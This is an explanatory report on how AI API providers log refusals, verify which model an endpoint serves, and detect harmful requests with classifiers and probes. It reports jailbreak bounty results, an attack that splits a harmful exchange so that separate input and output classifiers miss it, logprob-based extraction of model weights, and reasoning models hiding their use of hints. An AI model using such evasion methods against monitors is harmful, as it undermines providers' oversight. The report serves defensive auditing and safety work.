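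The last branch follows the rule of fail-safe defaults, so the program shows an answer only if it has a positive sign that the answer is complete. The sample code in Anthropic's own guide does the opposite. It handles five stop reasons by name and treats any other as a finished answer. If Anthropic later added a stop reason for some kind of failure, a program copied from the sample would display whatever text came with it.

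Google's Interactions API returns an error for every refusal, and even a careless program is unlikely to show an error to a customer as an answer. This format therefore does less damage than Anthropic's when programmers haven't read the documentation. However, many programs retry errors automatically, and a 400 error normally means the request was faulty, even though the filter may have stopped something the model wrote in reply to a harmless question. Anthropic's format is more accurate and works well for programmers who have read the documentation.

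### Logs

To dispute a refusal, the company needs a record of it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks customers reporting a mistaken block to provide the request identifier, the exact message, the model, and the date and time. Sometimes the identifier is almost the only information available. In *Responses API with background=true returning generic "An error occurred" mid-stream* (2026), a developer described streams that broke off with a general error message and an identifier, and could only guess from the identifier's prefix which part of OpenAI's system had failed.

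A log should also cover every attempt to answer a request. When a second model answers after Fable 5 declines, Anthropic's response includes a list called usage.iterations, with an entry for each attempt. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5 read 535 tokens and wrote nothing, and Claude Opus 4.8 then answered in 264 tokens. The usage object's top-level totals cover only the second attempt, so a company that saved just the answer's text and these totals would have no record that Fable 5 declined. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and watching the gap between the two counts. A widening gap means more customers are getting no answer.

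Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how the system is working. Article 19 will require providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. Both articles have the same postponed dates as the rules on instructions for use, so neither applies before 2 December 2027.

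A firm that sells software for sorting job applications would have these duties as the system's provider, even if the underlying model runs on OpenAI's servers. Article 12 prescribes the log's contents only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, so the firm could argue that times, identifiers and stop reasons are enough. Such a log would be of little use for investigating a rejected applicant's complaint, which would require seeing what the model read and wrote.

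Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after it has handled the request. A hospital or law firm may insist on this because a provider cannot leak text it no longer has. However, the provider also cannot look back over a month of requests to find an attacker who split one forbidden question into twenty harmless ones. This is probably why OpenAI applies additional checks to individual requests from these customers.

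The recruitment firm can have such a contract and still comply with Article 19, because the contract restricts only the model's provider. The firm can store prompts and answers on its own servers, within the limits of data protection law. But its log will lack any information the provider had but did not return, such as a classifier's score, and the provider will have no copy of the text to compare with the firm's.

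A hash could partly close this gap. It is a short code that software calculates from a text and that can't be directly reversed to recover the text. Anthropic already stores one for about an hour after a fallback, along with the name of the model that answered, so that it can send the next request in the conversation to the same model. If providers kept hashes for longer, a firm could prove that the prompt in its log is the one the provider received. However, someone could work out a short message by guessing the text and checking whether the hash matches. The contract would also have to permit this use of hashes.

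### What providers leave out of the response

Models such as Claude Fable 5 write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Anthropic offers callers summaries of this reasoning, but asking the model to reproduce the reasoning itself can lead to a refusal in the category "reasoning_extraction". The backup company could trigger this refusal by accident if it added a fifth field called "reasoning" to its JSON format so that staff could see why the model thought version 4.2 was affected. Anthropic lists this kind of field as a common cause of such refusals. Anthropic doesn't recommend another model for retrying these requests, so the company would have to change its instructions. It could still ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind an answer.

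The main reason to withhold reasoning is commercial, since a rival could train its own model on the text. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons when it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024. Another reason is safety, since the reasoning may contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer.

Auditors lose considerable information when they see only a summary of a model's reasoning. The summary can omit, for example, that the model mentioned it was being tested. Even the full reasoning can leave out things that influenced the model's answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models hints to the answers of test questions and found that the models often used the hints without mentioning them. The full text is still useful evidence, and a provider could show it to auditors in confidence.

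Anthropic also does not publish its default routing rules, which determine the fallback model for each category of refusal. It does publish which fallback models a caller may choose, and each response includes the name of the model that answered. An auditor or an attacker could therefore work out the rules by sending enough requests that trigger refusals, so keeping the rules secret offers only weak protection. Anthropic presents default routing as a convenience because customers do not have to update their own lists of fallback models when its recommendations change. A dated list of past rules would preserve that convenience and let auditors see changes without repeating their tests.

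The case for restricting token probabilities is more technical. At each step, a model calculates a score for every token it could write next, and software converts the scores into probabilities. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The backup company's program could use these to pass a question to staff if, for example, the model wrote "true" in the "affected" field but had given it a probability of only 0.52.

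In March 2024, two groups of researchers showed that these numbers leak details of the model. They were Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Both relied on the way a model's last layer calculates the scores:

scores = W × h

Here h is a list of d numbers that the model has computed from the text so far, and W is a fixed table of weights with d columns and a row for each token. A model might have 100,000 tokens to choose from but a d of only 4,000, so each list of scores is a mixture of the same 4,000 columns. Someone who collects 5,000 such lists can measure d by finding that only 4,000 of them are independent and the rest are mixtures of those. Further algebra recovers W, apart from an unknown transformation of its columns.

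The interfaces returned only the few highest token probabilities, but they also let callers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the whole list by raising one token after another into the top few. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and estimated that the same attack on the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI kept token probabilities, which are still an optional field in the format its reference describes.

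The leak was real, but it exposed only one layer, which is a small part of a model. Knowing d helps a rival estimate the model's size but doesn't help someone who wants attack instructions. Auditors learn far more from a list of probabilities than from a single answer, so they need fewer requests to compare two endpoints. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that the leak itself can serve transparency, because the pattern in the scores identifies the model and can reveal an unannounced change. The cheapest attacks needed both the probabilities and the ability to alter scores. A provider that prevents callers from combining the two removes much of the risk and can still show auditors the top few probabilities.

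## Checking that an endpoint serves the model it names

The provider's software writes a model name into each response, but it could write the same name if someone had loaded different weights, so the name does not prove which model produced the response.

The backup company has a practical reason to check that the endpoint serves the model it names. Its test with 300 requests for attack instructions applies only to the system that produced those responses. If a different system later answers customers, the company knows much less about its assistant than it thinks.

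### How the name can be wrong

An endpoint may run an entirely different model from the one it names, and the best evidence of this comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that sold access to models such as GPT-5 outside the official channels, and 187 academic papers that had used them. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services by fingerprinting, sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one named. At two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download.

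A fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence, and some of the eleven matches are hard to explain as fraud. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5, which costs more to run. In a trial with known models, the fingerprint wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions, so errors probably can't explain all eleven matches.

A different model refuses different requests, so safety tests of the named model don't apply to it. Zhang and colleagues also tried known tricks for getting round refusals and scored how harmful the answers were. With one trick, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 at Google's own endpoint and about 0.67 at the resellers, so anyone who had tested it through a reseller would have thought Google's model safer than it was. An endpoint can apparently pass an identity test and still behave very differently from the official one. All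 three resellers' versions had the right fingerprint, but they answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent at Google's endpoint.

A compressed copy is harder to notice. Providers can save memory through quantization, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 percent on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.84 percent at 8 bits. Safety depends more on rare cases. A copy that complied with one harmful request in 300, where the original complied with one in 3,000, could get the same general knowledge score.

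A provider can also mix models, sending only some requests to a cheaper one. If it diverts 10 percent at random, a customer who asks ten questions has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer from the substitute. It could also recognise well-known test questions and reserve the genuine model for those. Safety tests built from public question sets would then give excellent results that don't reflect the answers ordinary customers get.

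Finally, an endpoint can name its model correctly while a serving fault changes what the model writes. The weights are right, but the software or hardware running them is not working as it did during the safety tests. Hidden instructions can have a similar effect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees. A moving alias or a fallback for safety reasons also changes which model answers, but the provider can disclose both.

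### The audit as a hypothesis test

Models choose their words partly at random, so a single response is weak evidence of which model produced it. An auditor has to collect many responses and test whether the named model could plausibly have produced them. The null hypothesis is that all the responses come from the named model under legitimate settings, and the alternative is that at least some come from something else.

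A good audit has a low false-alarm rate and high power. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the audit flags an honest endpoint. Power is the probability that it flags an endpoint that substitutes another model. Power depends on the substitute model, the share of requests diverted to it and the number of responses collected.

Suppose the backup company collects 200 responses and has software that scores how unusual each one would be for the named model. The software uses this score to flag responses, and it flags 1 percent of the named model's and 30 percent of the substitute's. The company will raise an alarm if the software flags six or more of the 200.

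| | Honest endpoint | 10% substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flags from the named model | 200 × 0.01 = 2.0 | 180 × 0.01 = 1.8 |
| Expected flags from the substitute | 0 | 20 × 0.30 = 6.0 |
| Expected flags in total | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| Probability of six or more | 1.7% | 79% |

The last row uses the Poisson approximation, in which the probability of exactly k flags, when the auditor expects m, is e<sup>−m</sup>m<sup>k</sup>/k!. If the provider substitutes only 5 percent of responses, power falls to 37 percent. A company that ran the 200-response audit every month would have about an 18 percent chance of accusing an honest provider at least once a year. Checking 400 responses, with an alarm at ten flags, raises power against 10 percent substitution to 95 percent and reduces false alarms to below 1 percent per audit.

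"Legitimate settings" are hard to define because honest providers choose different temperatures and repetition penalties and add their own default instructions, often without documenting these choices. Suppose one such setting raises the share of flagged responses from 1 percent to 3 percent. The alarm at six flags would then go off 55 percent of the time for an endpoint that serves the model it names. Raising the threshold to twelve flags cuts the false alarm rate to 2 percent, but it also cuts the chance of detecting the 10 percent substitution in the table from 79 percent to about 10 percent.

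### What simple comparisons miss

Cai and colleagues first tried three obvious methods. They asked each model who it was 500 times. The models named their family and developer but almost never gave their size or compression correctly, and an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" made most of them answer wrongly. Next, they trained classifiers on 10,000 responses from each version to tell compressed copies from originals by their style, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Finally, they set the temperature to zero and looked for identical text. Across 100 questions, no commercial service's output exactly matched a local copy's, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

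They also tested model equality testing, a statistical method that Irena Gao and colleagues had introduced in 2024. The auditor sends 25 prompts repeatedly to the endpoint and to a trusted copy, and keeps up to 50 tokens of each response. For any two responses to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. If both sources are the same model, two responses from different sources should agree about as often as two from the same source. The test statistic is

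difference = (agreement within A) + (agreement within B) − 2 × (agreement between A and B)

To judge whether the difference is too large to be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the responses between the two groups 1,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

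This test detected 8-bit copies of the smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, even when every response came from the copy. It did better on the 70-billion-parameter models, but no better than chance when Cai and colleagues drew only a fifth of the responses from the compressed copy. Log probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but the provider has to return them, and the auditor needs the model's weights to calculate what they should be.

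### Ranking and scoring each response

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted a test that a provider could not recognise as one. It uses ordinary questions and sends each of them once:

1. Send 100 real user questions to the endpoint, and generate 100 responses to each on a local copy of the named model.
2. Score every response. For each token, look up its place in the local model's list of candidates, from most to least probable, take the logarithm, and average over the response.
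3. Find where the endpoint's response falls among the 100 local ones. If 37 of them score lower, its rank is 0.37.
4. Check whether the 100 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the two models are the same. Too many high ranks, for example, mean that the endpoint tends to choose words the named model finds unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all rates of substitution, from none to every request. The average was 39 to 64 percent against 4-bit copies, depending on the model, but only 5 to 13 percent against 8-bit copies, so the test misses most of those. It was 86 to 90 percent against hidden instructions to ignore the model's rules. Such instructions matter more for safety than compression does, because they can undo refusals while the weights and the name stay the same.

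The test also flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two commercial hosts nearly every time. That shows a difference from the local copy, but not its cause. Formatting alone can mislead an audit. Model equality testing flagged one host's Mistral model every time because the host left out a space at the start of each response. Most of the difference vanished when the researchers restored the space.

The newest of these methods deals directly with the problem of legitimate settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, start from the observation that an honest provider's settings shift all of its responses together, while a substitute adds individual responses that look odd. The audit works as follows:

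1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint and keep one response to each.
2. Run each response through a local copy of the named model. For every token, calculate its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and subtract the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point.
3. Add up these differences over the response and divide by their expected spread:

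   z = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(sum of variances)

4. Find the one temperature at which the 200 values of z add up to roughly zero. This absorbs most of the shift that comes from the provider's settings.
5. Count the responses that still have a z above 3.
6. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, the auditor simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and finds, for each, a count that 95 percent of those audits do not exceed. The largest of these counts is the threshold.

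The thresholds ranged from five to eight odd responses in 200. Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from commercial endpoints, including 26 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B that they classed as honest and ordinary. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. No honest endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9 percent. The table shows the power against the main substitute for each model, which was a previous release for Qwen and a cheaper model from the same family for Gemma.

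| Named model | Longest response | Highest false-alarm rate | Power, 10% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

Power was at least 69 percent in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, model and length. These are good results for so few requests, especially since the older tests, which the company adapted for the comparison, had no power on the short responses. But the researchers simulated the substitutions by mixing real responses from substitutes with text from their own copy of the named model. They also could not be certain that the 26 endpoints were honest. They judged this from the providers' documentation and a short check of whether the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting.

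The method failed against one deployment of the previous Qwen release. With long responses from the developer's own platform, it never detected 10 percent substitution, even with 400 requests. Endpoints serving 4-bit copies nearly always passed when responses were short. An endpoint that openly adds its own instructions was flagged in 79 to 99 percent of audits, so an alarm is a reason to ask the provider questions, but it may have an innocent explanation.

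### Closed models

Both methods require the model's weights, as does checking log probabilities against a trusted copy. The backup company could use them on an open-weight model such as Qwen rented from a hosting firm, but not on Claude or GPT, whose weights are secret.

Someone who buys access to a closed model from a reseller can still compare the reseller's endpoint with the official one, as Zhang and colleagues did. People outside the company can compare the official endpoint only with its own earlier behaviour. That comparison can detect a change, but it can't show which model the endpoint served to begin with.

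Chauvin and colleagues checked endpoints cheaply by sending them the single letter "x" every hour and asking for one token with its log probabilities. Log probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of further training. A year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices costs about 14 cents, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. They found nine likely changes in a combined 4.1 years of monitoring 14 endpoints at the host Fireworks. However, the test needs log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

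*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the text it returns. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest temperature, most prompts give the same first token every time, but these prompts sometimes give one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model's weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of them. To find such prompts, the auditor sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that produced different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

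The test requires setting the temperature, so callers cannot run it in this form on Anthropic's newest API version, which no longer has that setting. Where the test still works, the backup company could not tell from an alarm what had changed, but it would have good reason to send the 300 requests for attack instructions again.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Even a provider that has the weights and intends to serve the right model can take weeks to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September that year.

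| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fix first deployed 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | Rolled back 2 September |
| Compiler bug exposed by new code | Late August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

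The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long inputs, at first affecting 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late that month, about three weeks after the fault began. The first fix came 30 days after the start. Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had found the causes, and it closed the incident on 17 September.

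Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random.

In the worked example, the fault would have been hard to detect in its early phase. If the score flagged 30 percent of misrouted responses, an audit of 200 responses would have had about a 4 percent chance of raising the alarm while the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests. Once the fault affected 16 percent of requests, the chance would have been 97 percent. Because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, one customer might have got only degraded answers while another saw no problem.

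Anthropic reported worse quality but did not report any harmful answers. Still, the compiler bug shows how a fault could affect safety. If the most probable next token begins a refusal and the software drops it, the model has to begin differently, and no safety test on a working system would have covered that. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which callers cannot check directly.

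### Hardware attestation

Statistical tests try to infer from the outside what a server is running. With hardware attestation, the server's own processor provides signed evidence of it. The processor runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the owner of the machine cannot read or alter. Cai and colleagues describe how an endpoint could use one:

1. As the protected system starts, the processor calculates hashes of the core of the operating system, its startup files and its settings. A program in the startup files then checks the disk, so that the evidence also covers the software that runs the model.
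2. That software calculates a hash of the weights and checks that it is the one that belongs to the model's name.
3. It creates a pair of cryptographic keys, which callers use to confirm that they are connected to the protected software and that the provider cannot interfere with the traffic.
4. The processor signs a report of its measurements. The caller verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the published software.

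The signature covers the software directly and the weights indirectly, because the software checks them. This only works if the software is open for inspection. Otherwise the provider could sign a program that secretly forwards every tenth request to a cheaper model.

For an open-weight model, anyone can calculate the correct hash and confirm that the endpoint uses the published weights. For a closed model, attestation can prove only that the same name always goes with the same weights. That would still assure the backup company that its customers get the model its staff tested. If Anthropic also printed the hash in its system card, callers could link the published safety results to the endpoint without Anthropic revealing the weights.

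Protection seems to slow models modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. With 64 requests at once, protection raised the time to the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds and reduced total output by just under 3 percent. With a single request, it reduced output by 15 percent. But this was a small model on one chip. Anthropic divides its models across tens of chips or more and uses hardware from three makers, so the slowdown there could be quite different. The larger obstacle is that providers have to choose to offer attestation, and callers cannot add it themselves.

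Callers must also trust the maker of the processor instead of the provider, and the signature does not show whether the answers are safe. It would not have exposed Anthropic's compiler bug either, because the processor would have measured the faulty software correctly and signed the report.

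## How an endpoint detects a request or answer that breaks the rules

A correctly served model can still write attack instructions, so an endpoint also has to check what passes through it. Some checks are exact, with ordinary software comparing a request with a rule and always giving the same result for the same request. Others are statistical, because a classifier can only estimate whether a text is harmful and will sometimes be wrong.

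| Check | What goes in | What comes out | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The secret key | An account, or an error | First |
| Rate limit | The account's recent number of requests | Accept or reject | Before the model starts |
| Format | The request, and later the answer | Valid or invalid | On arrival, and during or after generation |
| Permissions | A tool call and the list of permitted tools | Allow or block | Before each tool call runs |
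| Input classifier | The question and the conversation before it | A score for harm | Usually before the model answers |
| Output classifier | The answer so far, sometimes with the question | A score that changes as the text grows | During generation |
| Activation probe | Numbers the model computes as it reads and writes | A score for each token | During generation |

### Exact checks

An exact check needs a rule that someone can write down completely, such as the list of tools the support assistant may use. A rate limit is even simpler because the server only counts each account's requests. If the limit is 60 a minute, the sixty-first request in that minute gets an error. The count doesn't show whether the requests come from an attack or heavy legitimate use, but the limit slows down anyone who needs thousands of attempts to find a wording that works.

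These checks matter most when a model can take actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the controls on an agent that writes and runs code. By default, the agent has no network access and can change files only in its current workspace. A user can allow access to a list of approved sites. When the agent runs on a user's own computer, the operating system enforces these limits regardless of what the model writes, unless the user approves an exception.

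Programmers can also write exact rules about language, but these work less well. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 text patterns on actions an agent might propose, including 560 that a safe system should block. The patterns missed 13.4 percent of the 560, and 52.9 percent of those involving cloud services and similar infrastructure, which the patterns were not written for. A cruder set of 50 patterns missed 85.7 percent of the 560.

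### Classifiers on the question, the answer and the model

An input classifier is often a language model that the provider has trained further to judge text. It scores the customer's question, for example from 0 to 1, before the main model answers. The question about how an attacker would use the flaw in version 4.2 therefore gets the same score whether the answer turns out to be a general warning or a working attack.

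An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it can estimate how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the endpoint stops the stream when the estimate passes a threshold. The first lines are hard to judge because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words.

An activation probe uses the model's own intermediate results. At every token, the model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next one. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

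score = σ(w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + b)

Here the a's are activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. They average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word with a high score does not stop an answer.

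The backup company could run its own classifiers on questions and answers. It couldn't run a probe on a closed model, because the provider's API doesn't return activations.

### Thresholds when attacks are rare

Someone has to set the threshold score at which the endpoint acts. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and at the chosen threshold the classifier misses 5 percent of harmful requests and flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful requests but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its flags are correct.

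The table compares this with a lower threshold, and with the same classifier on traffic that contains many more attacks.

| | First example | Lower threshold | More attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a million | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Caught | 95 | 99 | 9,500 |
| Missed | 5 | 1 | 500 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 990 |
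| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 1% | 91% |

The lower threshold catches four more harmful requests and flags 9,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the four requests are for help with a chemical weapon, but not if they are for insults. In the last column, the share of flags that are correct is ten times higher, although the classifier is no better. Customers can learn very little from this share unless the provider also reports how common attacks were in the test.

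The false positive rate also depends on who is asking. The backup company's customers ask about security flaws far more often than the average person, so a cybersecurity classifier will probably flag their harmless questions at a higher rate than the provider's average.

A single flag is weak evidence against a customer, but several can be strong evidence. In this example, someone who sends 20 harmful requests can expect 19 flags, while someone who sends 20 harmless ones has a 2 percent chance of getting any. The 2 percent figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but a security researcher might set off the same false alarm every day.

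OpenAI tracks risk by account over time, but the backup company's customers all share its account. OpenAI lets such companies send an identifier for each end user, so it can attribute flags to one customer instead of the whole company.

### Probability and severity

A classifier can estimate every probability correctly and still let a severely harmful request through. Google rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and callers choose the level at which blocking starts. The rating doesn't measure how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence more severe.

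Suppose a filter blocks any message that is more than 50 percent likely to break a rule. It blocks a message with an 80 percent chance of being an insult and passes one with a 10 percent chance of being a request for help with a nerve agent. If helping with a nerve agent is a thousand times as harmful as an insult, the message it passes has 125 times the expected harm of the one it blocks (0.1 × 1,000 ÷ 0.8).

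A provider can reduce this error by setting a lower threshold for the worst harms. It can also prevent callers from turning off certain protections. Google's adjustable filters, for categories such as harassment and hate speech, are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but callers cannot switch off its protection against certain other harms, such as content that endangers children.

### Constitutional Classifiers

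Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than most providers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first generation, which consisted of an input classifier and an output classifier. They made them as follows:

1. They wrote a constitution, here meaning a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
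2. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers in every category.
3. Software translated, reworded and disguised these examples, and a model invented new attacks to add to them.
4. The researchers trained language models to separate the restricted examples from the permitted ones and from a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
5. They set limits on false positives, such as at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on one set of long conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

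To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add a category to the constitution and generate new examples.

The main test looked for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a product.

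A second version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7 percent. People usually cite these figures, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on a different system.

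One participant appeared to have beaten the prototype, but the output classifier had flagged the answers and a programming error had let the endpoint send up to 128 more tokens. A provider has to test the whole endpoint, because an accurate classifier doesn't help if the software keeps sending flagged answers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* acknowledges that a bug bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

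Cunningham and colleagues then found that an attacker could make the question and the answer each look harmless by itself, because the input classifier judged only the question and the output classifier judged only the answer. These attacks had a drawback for the attacker, since they also made the model less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack reduced its accuracy from 74 percent to 32 percent and another to 49 percent. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50 percent more to run.

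The final design has two stages. A probe monitors every exchange, and anything above its threshold goes to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, before they become probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tried this for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, running the system alongside the live service to see what it would do. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. In a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would be refused. If only 100 of the million were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes.

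The table compares the designs. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Added compute, first generation = 100 | Serious breaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
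| Two stages without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and convincing, and it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the new system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running a model, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent.

Refusals improved less than Anthropic's figure of 87 percent suggests. That figure describes a fall from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but the first-generation system in the table refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

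The evidence only suggests that the final system is harder to break. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, which is encouraging. However, participants in the bounty programme had also failed to find one that fully worked against the two-stage system without a probe, and experts outside the programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

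### OpenAI's figures for cybersecurity

OpenAI also used two stages for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026. First, a fast classifier checks whether a text is about cybersecurity. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90 percent of such texts. Then a reasoning model sorts the flagged texts by danger. The customer's question about version 4.2 would almost certainly reach the second stage, which would have to take into account that most people who ask it want to protect themselves.

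On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage caught 77.8 percent of the user prompts and 88.8 percent of the model responses that it should have flagged. Of the flags it raised, 37.1 percent were correct for prompts and 24.1 percent for responses. The same table lists "system reliability" above 99.9 percent, but that figure is not a detection rate.

The difficult set included borderline requests and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the miss rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower. The share of flags that are correct could be higher or lower there, because ordinary requests are easier to judge but attacks are much rarer.

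OpenAI also paid people to attack the second stage. In one campaign, they spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful texts that it failed to block, and experts confirmed 132 of them. In another, they found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, an average of one every 229 hours. OpenAI judged that its other safeguards were sufficient and released the model.

This result is not comparable with Anthropic's, which looks much better, because the tests used different questions and standards of success. Cybersecurity is probably also a harder subject for a classifier, because defenders need much of the same information as attackers, while very few customers have a legitimate need for detailed help with chemical weapons.

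### When several checks miss the same request

Both companies' two-stage systems are cascades, in which the second stage checks only what the first flags. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the second stage can't catch a harmful request that the first misses. If each stage misses 10 percent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, the cascade misses 19 percent. Providers therefore set the first stage's threshold low and accept that it will flag many harmless texts.

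An endpoint can instead run every check on everything and block whatever any check flags. A harmful request then gets through only if every check misses it. If their errors were independent, three checks that each miss 10 percent of harmful requests would together miss 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same multiplication to show how several imperfect protections could reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion.

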